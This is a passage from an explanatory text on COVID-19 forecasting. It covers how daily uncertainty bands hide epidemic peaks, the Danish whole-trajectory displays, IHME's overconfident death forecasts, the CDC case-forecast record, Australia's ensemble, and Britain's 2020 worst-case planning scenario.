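The 25% of trajectories that a reader might expect to peak above the 75th percentile line is the minimum, apart from ties. On the day when the line is highest, a quarter of the trajectories are above it. Each of them peaks at least as high as its value that day, and the line is never higher, so its peak is above the line whenever it occurs. Any share beyond 25% comes from trajectories that are not above the line that day but peak above it on another day.

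This may explain why the share was smallest with good distancing. Many of the simulated outbreaks would then have declined from the start, so they would all have peaked in the first few days.

The 67% is not the chance that a hospital runs out of beds, because it includes peaks that are above the line on the day they occur but below the line's highest point. For example, a small early wave might peak at 400 patients in July, when the line is at 300, and the line might later rise to 1,500. That peak counts as above the line, but a hospital with 1,500 beds could easily handle it. A planner who prepares for the line's highest point needs to know what share of peaks exceed that point. With the worst distancing, that share must have been between 25% and 67%.

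The large summer wave in the more pessimistic Danish scenarios never came. Græsbøll and Christiansen attribute this partly to the season. A student who fitted the model to 2020 admissions estimated that the risk of infection per contact was 31% to 40% lower in summer than in winter. In the spring of 2020 the group had expected a seasonal effect but had too little data to estimate it, so its simulations included no seasonal effect after the date they were run. Hiding the peaks therefore did no harm that summer. The Danish case shows how much of an ensemble a band can leave out, but the ensemble itself was too pessimistic about the summer, and a chart that displayed the peaks would have shown hospitals even higher ones that did not happen.

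### Ranking whole trajectories

Juul and colleagues propose treating each trajectory as a single object. In the press release, Juul puts the question as "Is the entire simulated infection curve probable or not?" Their main display is the curve box plot, which modellers can make from simulations they already have:

1. Draw a small number of trajectories at random from the ensemble.
2. For each day, mark the highest and lowest values among those drawn. The marks form an envelope around them.
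3. Compare every trajectory in the ensemble with this envelope, and give a point to each one that stays inside it.
4. Repeat with a new random draw, many times, and add up the points.
5. Rank the trajectories by their points. Those with the most are the most central. Shade the area that the most central half covers, and in a lighter colour the area that the most central 90% cover.

The result looks much like an ordinary forecast band, but it contains complete trajectories, including their peaks. The top of the lighter area must be at least as high as 90% of the simulated peaks, so on Transmithaca it would have to be above 4,000. In this respect the lighter area is a whole-path band for the ensemble, a type that other researchers have since developed for forecasts of real data.

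The top of the area can be higher than the 90th percentile of the peaks, because the procedure may leave out a trajectory for reasons other than its height. It may drop an epidemic of ordinary size that arrives very early, or one with two small waves where the others have one, and keep some of the highest peaks instead. A hospital that built enough beds for the top of the area would be reasonably safe but might pay for beds it didn't need.

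Modellers also have to choose how to score each trajectory. All-or-nothing scoring gives a trajectory no points if it leaves the envelope for even one day, while weighted scoring gives it partial credit for the time it spends inside.

The choice of scoring can change the ranking completely, as the ten epidemics show. Each epidemic is at 100 in its peak week, when no other is above 50, so it can stay inside an envelope only if it was one of the trajectories drawn to make that envelope. With all-or-nothing scoring, an epidemic's score is the number of times it was drawn, so the ranking is random. With weighted scoring, epidemics in the middle of the period do better than the first and last because they have neighbours on both sides. Either way, the shaded area made from the five most central epidemics would reach 100, so the peak would be visible. But readers could wrongly conclude that the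 five left out were less likely.

Real ensembles have hundreds of trajectories that overlap much more than these, so all-or-nothing scoring should usually work better than it does here. But in a long simulation of a noisy epidemic, each trajectory has many chances to leave the envelope for a day, so the weighted version seems safer.

Juul and colleagues also rank the trajectories by the height of their peaks. This suits a planner who cares about the worst day but not about whether the epidemic's shape was typical. If the modellers shade the area covered by the 90% of trajectories with the lowest peaks, the top of the shaded area is exactly the 90th percentile of peak heights. The early epidemic of ordinary size, which a curve box plot might have left out, is in the middle of this ranking. No ranking is correct for every purpose, so the chart needs a label stating which one the modellers used.

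### How long demand stays high

A curve box plot can mislead readers about duration in the same way as a pointwise band. The shaded area for the central five of the ten epidemics reaches 100 in five different weeks, although each epidemic is at 100 for only one week. It therefore helps to count how long each trajectory stays above a given level before summarising them.

Juul and colleagues do this with a heat map. One axis shows levels of daily hospital admissions, and the other shows numbers of consecutive days. The colour at each point shows how many simulated epidemics stay above that level for at least that many days. To calculate this, modellers find each simulated epidemic's longest unbroken run above each level, then count the epidemics whose runs are long enough.

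For the ten epidemics, a grid in weeks would show that all of them stay above 40 for three weeks in a row. All of them go above 60 for one week, but none does for two. A hospital that knew this might bring in temporary staff for one very bad week, but would have no reason to open a new ward for the season. Neither the pointwise band nor the peak distribution contains this information.

The grid leaves out dates, so it can't show when the bad week will come. Readers also need some time to learn to use it. A manager with a fixed number of beds needs only one row, and a sentence giving the chance of a shortage lasting more than a week might be more useful.

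### Plotting the peaks directly

In Britain, McCabe and colleagues found the same fault in their own projections of the need for intensive care in three Western European countries, which they had summarised with daily medians and bands. When they looked at the individual simulations, they saw that the summaries had obscured the peaks, and they suspected that this had also happened to other groups using the same methods.

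The researchers also found that day-by-day bands are most likely to hide peaks in certain models, such as those in which growing immunity slows the epidemic or the government brings in restrictions once enough people are ill. In both, a small difference early on changes the date on which the epidemic turns, so the trajectories soon rise and fall at different times. Random events make this worse. Most of the models that governments used for long-range planning in 2020 probably had at least one of these features.

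McCabe and colleagues agreed with the Danish diagnosis but had doubts about some of the solutions. They considered three existing ways to show whole trajectories: the curve box plot, a chart with a few representative trajectories from each tenth of the simulations (ranked by total cases), and a chart of every simulation, with those closer to the median drawn darker. All three show how epidemics can vary, but McCabe and colleagues believed that non-specialists would sometimes struggle to interpret them, and that modellers should instead plot the few quantities on which a decision depends.

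Their own charts use 100 simulations each of the fixed-date restrictions and the reactive restrictions described earlier. The first chart draws every simulation as a line, coloured by the height of its first peak. A second chart beside it shows each simulation as a dot, placed by the date and height of its first peak. A reader can use a dot's colour to trace the epidemic it came from.

With restrictions on fixed dates, the dots differ more in height than in date, and McCabe and colleagues conclude that officials should concentrate on providing more beds. With reactive restrictions, the dates vary widely too, so officials may also have to consider how quickly they can add beds. The daily medians did not show this difference.

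A third chart adds a line at 1,500 beds and shows how many simulations cross it, which gives the figures of 50% and 70%. For those that do, it also shows the first day of the shortage and how long it lasts. This is close to what a hospital manager needs for the rules on beds and precautions, because it gives the probability of crossing the line at any point in the whole period. Each percentage comes from only 100 simulations, so it could be off by about nine or ten points in either direction by chance. Running more simulations would reduce this error and take little extra computing.

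The direct approach requires modellers to know the decision in advance. A chart built around 1,500 beds is of little use to a region with 900. McCabe and colleagues mention interactive tools that let officials enter their own figures, but worry that too much choice would overwhelm them. They also suggest training specialists in communication, so that modellers do not have to do all of this themselves in an emergency.

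The claim that non-specialists find some of these charts hard to read is plausible, but McCabe and colleagues did not test it on officials or anyone else. A chart with 100 coloured lines may be no easier to read than a curve box plot. Their strongest point is that a single number, such as a 70% chance of running out of beds, needs no chart.

### When a daily band is the right summary

Pointwise bands are designed to show what to expect at a given time, and they do that correctly if the model is good. A laboratory manager ordering test kits for the second week of January needs the range of demand for that week, even if demand will be higher in February. Juul and colleagues accept this use but object to reading peaks from a summary that was never meant to show them.

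Daily or weekly bands are also easier to check than peak forecasts. Each week of an epidemic gives forecasters a new outcome to compare with that week's interval, so they soon learn something about their coverage, even though neighbouring weeks are not independent. Each wave has only one peak, so forecasters who published only peak distributions would have to wait years to find out whether they were well calibrated.

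The gap may hardly matter for short forecasts. Suppose a forecast covers the next two weeks of a growing epidemic, and the simulations differ mainly in how fast it grows. The trajectories then stay in the same order every day, with the fastest-growing one highest, so the top of the band on the last day is the right percentile of the highest value in the period. The gap becomes serious when the forecast is long enough for some trajectories to turn down while others are still climbing. It was clearly serious in the Danish simulations of 20 May, which covered more than four months.

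Modellers who still have the trajectories can easily publish the peaks alongside the usual band. If they publish only the band and discard the trajectories, nobody can recover the peaks later.

### What happened to the new displays

Danish officials do not seem to have adopted curve box plots or heat maps for their regular reports, even though the inventors were in the group that wrote the reports. Græsbøll and Christiansen described the group's progress in August 2021, eight months after the *Nature Physics* article. They listed many improvements to the models, including the addition of new virus variants, vaccination and a seasonal effect, and the use of nine age groups instead of two. They said the group had shown the effects of small changes in behaviour with uncertainty bands and scenarios.

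Their overview suggests that the group had more pressing problems. The government often chose measures other than those it had asked the modellers to simulate, so nobody could fairly compare the projections with what happened. In March 2021, several scenarios showed infections rising as the country reopened. The government responded with automatic lockdowns in any municipality with too many cases, and infections stayed well below the projections. A curve box plot of the same simulations would also have overestimated infections, because none of them included the lockdowns.

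The group became more careful about naming a likely course. In Statens Serum Institut's *Ekspertrapport af d. 20. september 2021* (2021), it presented its results as possible scenarios and said it could not pick out a most likely one because too many inputs were uncertain. It also planned short updates every few weeks, each looking six weeks ahead. Trajectories have less time to diverge in timing over six weeks, so this change probably reduced the problem with peaks, whether or not the group intended it.

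The public still got ranges for particular dates. In early November 2021, The Local's *Covid-19* (2021) reported the group's latest forecast as 2,000 to 4,500 infections a day in early December. That was a proper answer for early December, but a hospital manager would also have wanted to know how high the winter wave might go and when it might peak.

Researchers have used the idea more than officials have. At least one other group of modellers has written its own code for the ranking, to choose which simulated epidemics to plot. From 2022, some hubs that combine forecasts from many teams began to collect whole trajectories so that they could calculate the peaks themselves.

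## US death and case forecasts that missed the surges, 2020–2021

Publishing the peaks of simulations helps only if some of the simulations resemble what actually happens. In 2020 and 2021, actual deaths or cases often fell outside the intervals of the best-known US forecasts, even just a day or a week ahead. A day-by-day band hides very little over such short periods, so the main problem was that the models' intervals were too narrow.

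### A bell curve for every state

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, launched its public forecasts on 26 March 2020. They covered deaths and hospital demand in every American state for the next four months.

Most epidemic models at the time followed people as they moved from susceptible to infected to recovered. These models generally projected millions of deaths unless governments acted, and they could not account for how people and governments would respond. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, IHME's scientists for these reasons chose instead to fit a curve to past deaths and extend it.

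Aravkin (2020), who worked on the model at IHME, explains that it assumes daily deaths in each place follow a bell-shaped curve. The model estimates only the total number of deaths, the date when daily deaths peak, and how quickly they rise and fall. It shares information between places and lets the peak date depend on social distancing. The forecasts assumed that existing restrictions would stay and that states would introduce the remaining ones within 21 days.

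If b is the date of the peak, h its height and s a measure of the bell's width, daily deaths on day t are

d(t) = h · exp(−(t − b)² / 2s²)

The growth rate on day t is then (b − t)/s². It falls by the same amount every day, reaches zero at the peak and turns into a decline that gets faster and faster.

The peak of such a curve is hard to predict from early data. Suppose deaths are growing at a rate of 20% a day, and the rate is falling by one percentage point a day. The peak is 20 days away, at about 7 times the present number. If the rate is falling by only 0.8 points a day, the peak is 25 days away, at about 12 times the present number. A week or two of noisy death reports isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

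The bell shape also makes deaths fall as quickly as they rose. In the first case, deaths would be back at today's level in 40 days and close to zero in 60. As more data came in, Aravkin and colleagues saw that many real peaks were wider or lopsided. Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, a review of the model, noted that the method had trouble with slow declines and resurgences. A single bell curve has one peak, so it can't produce a second wave.

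### Why the intervals were so narrow

*IHME Model Uncertainty*, an explainer from April 2020, lists several ways the forecasts could be wrong. Deaths might not follow a bell curve. The model's statistical assumptions might be wrong. The three estimates for each state might be off, even if the curve was right. States might also report deaths late or miss them.

IHME's first intervals mostly reflected uncertainty in the curve's estimated parameters. Until 5 April, its modellers used a standard formula based on how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values. This method doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

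IHME's model also assumes that the errors on different days are independent. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, explain that they were not, because IHME fitted its curve to the running total of deaths, and each day's total includes the previous day's. If a state reports too many deaths on Monday, its totals for Tuesday and Wednesday are too high as well. The model treats the three totals as separate evidence, so it understates the uncertainty in its estimates.

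If 20 daily totals contain only as much information as five independent ones, the formula gives an interval half as wide as it should be. With bell-shaped errors, an interval labelled 95% would then contain only about 67% of outcomes.

### How the White House and hospitals used the forecasts

IHME developed the model at the request of the university's medical school, other hospital systems and state governments, according to Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020). The first version forecast that daily deaths nationwide would peak at 2,271 on 15 April and that total deaths would reach 81,114 by August. President Trump had said on 24 March that he wanted the country open by Easter. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House task force, told reporters that the model was part of the effort to persuade him to recommend distancing until at least 30 April,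 Nautilus reports.

Any forecast in the tens of thousands was a reason not to reopen at Easter, so that decision did not require precision. But officials also used the model for decisions that depended on the exact numbers. In Hawaii they had to decide whether to turn hotel rooms or a convention centre into extra hospital space, both expensive. According to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*, they turned to IHME's website because they had no other guidance and few or no epidemiologists to advise them. Because Hawaii had had fewer than five deaths, IHME estimated the state's hospital demand from the ratio of admissions to deaths in the seven American locations with the most cases.

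In April IHME forecast about 60,000 deaths for the whole first wave. The US passed that figure before the end of the month and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*. IHME's March forecast had a much wider interval, from about 38,000 to 162,000 deaths, which included the July figure. A planner who prepared for the top of that interval would have done far better than one who followed the central forecast.

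The forecasts also changed substantially. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, noted that the model's forecast of total deaths in New York rose by half in three days, from 10,243 to 15,546. They thought the charts would mislead less if IHME showed only the range, without the central line. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* reported similar complaints from epidemiologists who considered the model misleading for the public and policymakers.

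*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) partly defends IHME, arguing that the public and policymakers had misinterpreted the model. The forecasts did assume that distancing would stay in place, so they no longer applied to a state that reopened early. But early reopening can't explain the miss in April, because deaths follow infections by several weeks and most people who died that month had caught the virus before any state eased its restrictions. The rapid decline built into the bell curve is a more likely cause.

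### Testing the forecasts one day ahead

In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked whether the deaths reported each day in each state and the District of Columbia fell inside the 95% interval IHME had forecast the day before. If the intervals were calibrated, the reported number would fall outside them in two or three of these places a day.

| Day | Inside the interval | Fewer deaths than the interval | More deaths than the interval |
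|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |

The first version of the study became known for finding that deaths fell outside the forecast interval in as many as 70% of states, the figure reported in the University of Sydney's *US COVID-19 deaths poorly predicted by IHME model* (2020). In the revised version, the worst day was 1 April, when deaths fell outside the interval in 76% of states. If the errors were bell-shaped and centred on the forecast, the intervals that day were about a sixth as wide as they needed to be.

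The misses went in both directions. On 30 March most were in places with fewer deaths than forecast, and on 31 March most were in places with more. One would expect this pattern if the forecasts were roughly central but their intervals were too narrow. A planner could correct a forecast that is always too low by adding a fixed amount, but that would not correct these misses.

These forecasts did not improve as the forecast day approached, though forecasts usually do. For 1 April, the intervals issued three days ahead contained the outcome in 43% of places, compared with 37% for those issued two days ahead and 24% for those issued the day before. In places with many more deaths than forecast on 31 March, the forecasts made one and two days ahead had almost the same errors, so the extra day of data barely helped.

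Some readers who commented on *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, thought the test unfair. One lived in Montana, which had four deaths when the top of the interval was probably two or three, and doubted that the difference would change anybody's plans. Another pointed out that the forecasts were smooth while the reported deaths jumped up and down around them. The table fits this explanation, since 30 March was a Monday, when reports may still have been low after the weekend, and 31 March was a Tuesday, when offices may have been catching up.

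The readers were right that the height and date of the peak matter more to a hospital than tomorrow's deaths. But IHME published intervals for daily deaths, and those intervals have to allow for noise in the daily count. Suppose the expected number of deaths in a state tomorrow is known to be exactly 100. If the deaths are independent of each other, a 95% interval has to run from about 80 to 120, and irregular reporting requires a wider one. The four days share the same reporting problems across many states, so they are much weaker evidence than 200 separate tests would be. Even so, coverage of 24% to 49% is too far below 95% to be explained by chance.

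### IHME's later models

From 5 April, IHME calculated its intervals from the model's own past errors. Aravkin explains that the modellers refitted the model to earlier and shorter stretches of data, compared each forecast with what followed, and sorted the errors by how much data the model had and how far ahead the forecast was. Intervals calculated this way account for every source of error, including a wrong curve, as long as future errors resemble past ones. The modellers also began adding several bell curves together to allow wider and less symmetrical peaks.

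Coverage improved immediately. Marchant and colleagues found that from 5 April to the end of the month, the next-day intervals contained the reported deaths in 82% to 100% of places. But the intervals had become much wider, and the central forecasts were no more accurate than before and were usually too low after 17 April.

Marchant and colleagues doubted that such wide intervals were any use for policy, which seems too harsh. A hospital deciding how many beds to provide needs a high quantile, and it can get one from a wide interval that is right most of the time. If it used a narrow interval that is wrong three-quarters of the time, it would be planning around a number that only looks like a high quantile.

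In early May IHME combined its curve with a transmission model. It also smoothed the reported deaths before fitting, which removed much of the daily noise, and the intervals became narrow again. Coverage fell to 33% on 3 May and 23% on 4 May. This time most of the misses were in one direction, with 71% of places on 4 May reporting fewer deaths than the interval's lower bound. An interval around a smoothed trend may be reasonable to publish, but it is too narrow for predicting the next day's reported deaths.

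A third version, from 29 May, replaced the bell curve with a flexible curve that linked deaths to cases. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared it with six other models that covered many countries. For forecasts issued in October 2020, the third version's typical error in total deaths was 9.4% six weeks ahead and 24.6% twelve weeks ahead. Only one other model did better at either distance.

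Most of the team worked at IHME, though they published their data and code so others could check the result. A bigger problem is that they measured errors in the running total, including deaths before the forecast. Suppose 200,000 people have died and a model predicts 20,000 more deaths, but 40,000 more people die. The model missed half of the new deaths, yet its error in the total is only about 8%. The main results also concern central forecasts, so they don't show whether IHME's intervals had become reliable.

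Peaks remained hard to predict with any of the models. Forecasts made a week before the peak typically missed its date by eight days, and those made eight weeks before typically missed it by 29 days. Many models had no seasonal effect and projected flat or falling deaths in the northern winter of 2020–21, when deaths surged. *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models*, which tested IHME's model and three others, found that forecasts made three to six weeks ahead typically missed the height of the peak by around 50%.

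Friedman and colleagues suggest that hospital administrators might plan for the higher end of the forecast range while governments use the average. This advice agrees with the bed rule, but it protects a hospital only if the surge stays within that range.

### The national case forecasts

IHME's model was influential early on partly because it lacked competition. Becker's Hospital Review's *Updated COVID-19 peak dates, state by state* reported at the end of April 2020 that planners kept using the model, despite the criticism, because federal agencies had not provided a national one. By then the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had begun collecting death forecasts from many teams through the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a consortium. It added case forecasts in July and began posting a multi-model ensemble of them on its website on 6 August.

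Case forecasts looked especially useful because health departments usually learn of a case well before a death from the same wave of infections. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams for July 2020 to December 2021. The forecasts looked one to four weeks ahead. About 9.4 million were for counties, 280,000 for states and territories, and 5,000 for the whole country.

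Each forecast consisted of seven quantiles, which give a median and 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. The researchers compared the teams with a simple baseline, which predicted that cases would stay at last week's level, with a margin of error based on the size of past changes.

### How the weighted interval score works

Coverage alone is a poor way to rank forecasts, because a forecaster can reach 100% by giving enormous intervals. Lopez and colleagues therefore also used the weighted interval score, which penalises wide intervals as well as misses. Bracher and colleagues recommended this score for epidemic forecasts partly because many teams published only intervals, and the logarithmic score common in earlier forecasting contests needs the full probability distribution.

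Let y be the outcome, m the median forecast and K the number of intervals. For each interval, let *l* and *u* be its lower and upper limits and ρ the probability it leaves out, so that ρ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Let d be the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit, or zero if the outcome is inside. The formula in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* can then be written as

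score = [ ½|y − m| + the sum over all intervals of ( ½ρ(*u* − *l*) + d ) ] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better. Raising the top of a 95% interval by one case adds 0.025 to the sum in the brackets, and subtracts 1 if the outcome is above the interval. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above it is more than 2.5%. This is the bed rule again, so forecasters get the best expected score by giving the quantiles they believe.

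An average score can still favour a model that fails in every surge. Take two forecasts with a median of 1,000 cases:

| | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval | Score if 1,000 cases | Score if 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 950–1,050 | 900–1,100 | 850–1,150 | 15 | 929 |
| Wide | 800–1,200 | 600–1,400 | 400–1,600 | 60 | 717 |

The narrow forecast scores 45 points better in a quiet week and 212 points worse in a surge. If cases double in fewer than about one week in six and stay level otherwise, the narrow forecast scores better on average. A hospital that needs warning of surges might still prefer the wide one.

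### How the case forecasts performed

Most of the case forecasts were overconfident. The worst model's 95% intervals contained only 23% of outcomes, and no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% at any geographic scale. Only seven models scored better than the baseline for states, and 11 for the country as a whole.

One model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes for the country, states and counties. But its forecasts ended in June 2021, before the Delta variant caused a new surge, so they don't cover two of the three surges that the other models forecast least accurately.

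Coverage of the 95% intervals was worst, below 50%, during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when forecasts mattered most. In November 2020, as the first of these waves began, the multi-model ensemble's 95% intervals missed the actual count in more than half of states and territories, even one week ahead. The ensemble was generally among the most reliable forecasts, and many of its member models did worse.

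Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, to sort the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Teams generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. The January 2021 forecasts missed a steep national decline, and their 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases only for the first week ahead. Confident predictions of an increase were most common for peak weeks, when the increase was ending.

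The baseline beat most teams in the rising and falling phases, although it always predicted no change. Its intervals were wider, so it was badly wrong less often. The multi-model ensemble, however, beat the baseline in all four phases.

Forecasts for December 2021 were the worst. In the last set that CDC posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead. CDC stopped posting case forecasts that month, after repeated periods of low coverage, as the Omicron wave was growing.

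Lopez and colleagues found that forecasts of deaths did better than forecasts of cases during the pandemic. Forecasters could use reported cases to predict deaths a few weeks later, but they had no equally good early sign of the cases themselves. The researchers also checked whether bad data explained the poor case forecasts, but leaving out weeks with revised or very unusual counts barely changed the results.

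### How an average hides the surges

Good average coverage can hide poor coverage in surges. Suppose cases surge in 10% of weeks, and the 95% intervals contain 99% of outcomes in the other weeks but only 59% in the surges. Average coverage is then 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%, or 95%, exactly what the intervals are supposed to achieve.

Quiet weeks are easy to forecast because a modest interval around last week's number usually contains this week's. In the US data, nearly every team's coverage was highest in the low phase. Coverage averaged over places can also look high when most of them are quiet and a few have surges.

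The average coverage figure also counts outcomes above the interval the same as outcomes below it. A hospital that relied on the forecasts could have too few beds in November and too many in January, but patients can die from the shortage. The hospital would learn more from the share of outcomes above the top of the interval.

### Why models miss turning points

Many forecasting models estimate how fast cases have been growing and assume that the rate will continue or change slowly. This works well for most of an epidemic but fails when growth starts or stops.

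Suppose a city has a steady 1,000 cases a week, and then cases start to grow by half every week. A forecaster predicts cases four weeks ahead by continuing the average growth rate of the last three weeks. After one week of growth there are 1,500 cases. Two of the last three weeks were flat, so the forecast is about 2,600, but the actual number four weeks later is about 7,600. By then cases have grown by half in each of the last three weeks, so the forecaster predicts about 38,000 for four weeks after that. If the epidemic peaks at 7,600, the second forecast is at least five times the actual number.

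The prediction intervals fail along with the central forecast. If the forecaster sets their width from errors in the flat weeks, they will be narrow just as growth begins. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period, although such changes can start or end a wave. Delays in testing and reporting add to the errors, because growth may be well under way before it appears in the data.

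Forecasts made during a surge can also be too high. Sudhakar and colleagues studied a University of Texas model of the area around Austin, which simulated transmission and used mobile phone data to track distancing. Its designers had also corrected IHME's mistake of treating running totals as independent. The model tended to forecast too many hospital and intensive-care patients, especially while numbers were rising. Friedman and colleagues suggest that transmission models tend to do this because they can let infections keep doubling, while real people grow cautious and governments bring in restrictions. Planners therefore need to know whether a particular model's forecasts have usually been too high or too low.

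### Australia's forecasts around peaks

Australia's forecasters were a smaller and closer-knit group than those in the United States. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, evaluated the weekly forecasts they had produced for the government from July 2020 to December 2022. Up to four teams each supplied 2,000 trajectories of daily cases for the next 28 days in each state and territory. The teams reviewed one another's results every week and left out models that looked wrong.

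Forecasts issued two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high. Those issued from one week before the peak to one week after it tended to be too high. The city example shows the same pattern, and the ensemble showed it even though its members included both transmission models and a purely statistical model.

Australian forecasts had better coverage than US forecasts for much of the period. Until the end of the Delta wave, when Australia was suppressing outbreaks quickly and case numbers were low, almost exactly half of outcomes fell inside the 50% intervals. When the country reopened and the first Omicron wave arrived, the forecasts became overconfident, first too low and then too high, and they placed the peaks one to two weeks late. The modellers changed their assumptions about immunity and testing, but when they refitted the models to the data, other estimates shifted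 to compensate and the forecasts changed little.

In June 2022 the group did predict a turning point. Its forecasts of 11 June showed cases falling everywhere, in line with recent trends. Five days later, New South Wales supplied genetic data that let the modellers estimate how much faster a new variant, Omicron BA.5, was spreading. They added this estimate to the transmission models, and the next forecasts showed cases rising in every state and territory, although total cases were still falling. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

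The variant was already growing in June, but the decline of older variants hid its growth in the total. One success doesn't show that genetic data will always give enough warning, and a variant that spreads as fast as Omicron first did leaves little time to collect them. But it suggests that forecasters have more to gain from a new kind of evidence than from a better way of extending the old trend. The English influenza forecasts of November 2024 showed that the problem persists.

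### Withdrawing a forecast or publishing its record

In an earlier draft of their study, Lopez and colleagues warned that wrong forecasts can lead to bad policies, send resources to the wrong places and erode trust in health agencies. This is the best argument for CDC's decision. Most readers have no reason to doubt a 95% interval on a government website, but in a surge those intervals contained the actual count less than half the time. A hospital that relied on the interval's upper limit in December 2021 would have been less prepared than one that knew nobody could predict how high cases would go.

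However, planners still have to make decisions after a forecast is withdrawn. They may assume that next week will resemble this week, which is the baseline forecast without its margin of error, or they may turn to whatever model is easiest to find, as Hawaii's officials did in 2020. The multi-model ensemble had scored better than the baseline in every phase of the epidemic, so withdrawing it probably left some users with a worse guide.

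Forecasters can instead publish a forecast with the model's past errors. The Australian group did this by plotting the previous week's forecast against the new data in its weekly reports, which gave officials a rough idea of how far to trust the current one. *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization* describes a website, covidcompare.io, that shows forecasts of deaths beside their past errors. In its example, a policymaker in December 2020 finds that the best long-range model predicts falling deaths by March. The same model has been underestimating American deaths for four months, so the policymaker concludes that deaths may not fall as far as predicted.

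A forecast's recent record can be falsely reassuring. After a quiet month, last week's forecast will probably look excellent, even if a surge is about to begin. The record needs to come from earlier weeks like the present one. Suppose that in past weeks of rising cases, the actual number exceeded the top of the 95% interval 40% of the time. The top of the interval was then really about the 60th percentile. A manager who needs the 90th percentile would know to plan for considerably more than the top of the interval, but not exactly how much more.

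Publishing the forecasts' record by phase would have been better than withdrawing them, at least for hospitals and health departments with staff to use it. The case is weaker for the general public, because people are likely to share a chart without its warning. CDC should not have kept the 95% label on intervals that it knew had repeatedly failed in surges. It could have widened them using the errors from earlier surges. If the new intervals were too wide to guide a decision, planners would have known to prepare for a large range of outcomes.

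## The British worst-case plan of autumn 2020 and the move to several scenarios

British planners in October 2020 were using a plan with no interval, so wider intervals would not have helped them. The government had told hospitals and other services to prepare for a single worst case, in which England had 12,000 to 13,000 new COVID-19 infections a day throughout October. On 14 October, the government's modelling group estimated 43,000 to 74,000 a day.

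### The scenario of July 2020

The plan was a reasonable worst-case scenario, like the one British officials had used for swine flu in 2009. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, agreed it on 30 July 2020. SAGE and its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, chose the epidemic model. A co-chair of SPI-M-O agreed the scenario's course of infections with SAGE and officials from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The document was confidential, but The Spectator's *Covid in winter 2020, a worst-case scenario* later reprinted it.

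In the scenario, infections double by the end of August and double again in the first two weeks of September. People then reduce their contacts enough to bring the reproduction number down to about 1, so infections stay level until the end of October. In November, infections double every two weeks. After that, new measures hold contacts outside the home at half their normal level until the end of March, while schools stay open.

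On these assumptions, 356,000 people in the UK would need hospital treatment between July and March, and 85,000 would die. Demand would peak in late February and early March, with 25,000 patients in ordinary hospital beds and 6,000 in intensive care.

The paper told planners to "be conscious of the limitations of relying on a single scenario". It explained that the epidemic could reach a reasonable worst case in several ways, each difficult for different reasons, and that a higher starting number of infections could lead to a larger peak. It also advised care when applying the figures to small areas, where numbers would vary more. SAGE left the choice of scenario to the government, and Cabinet Office officials advised departments to use this one for planning.

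The document's stated purpose was to help local planners, but nobody could share it without the Cabinet Office's approval. So people outside government had little chance to notice how much the plan depended on action in mid-September.

An annex on deaths covered much smaller uncertainties. Officials raised the total by 7.8% to include people who would die at home or in places such as hospices, then lowered it by 7% to exclude people who would have died in those months anyway, so the two adjustments nearly cancelled out. If infections were doubling every two weeks, a four-week delay in stopping them would quadruple daily infections, but the document contained no version with such a delay.

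### Seven weeks of warnings

SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020), dated 16 September and updated two days later, shows that the modellers were already worried. They reminded SAGE that ministers had agreed to a scenario in which the government would act in mid-September to halt the rise in infections. The government had just limited gatherings to six people, and it was too early to see any effect.

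The modellers were unsure how many people were being infected. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which tested a sample of households, estimated 6,000 new infections a day in England in early September, in line with the scenario. Four epidemic models gave estimates of up to 38,000 a day, which the scenario did not reach until mid-November. SPI-M-O recommended giving more weight to the surveys, partly because the testing service was at capacity and its data had become hard to interpret.

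On 20 September, Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, presented the modelling group with a slide noting that the government, the National Health Service (NHS) and the contact-tracing service, Test and Trace, had all used the worst-case scenario for planning (McLean, 2020). In that scenario, 78,000 people were infected at any one time, and the latest estimate for England alone was 71,000. McLean expected the epidemic to exceed the scenario within days unless the government took immediate, decisive action. She also warned that Test and Trace would not work effectively in a large second wave.

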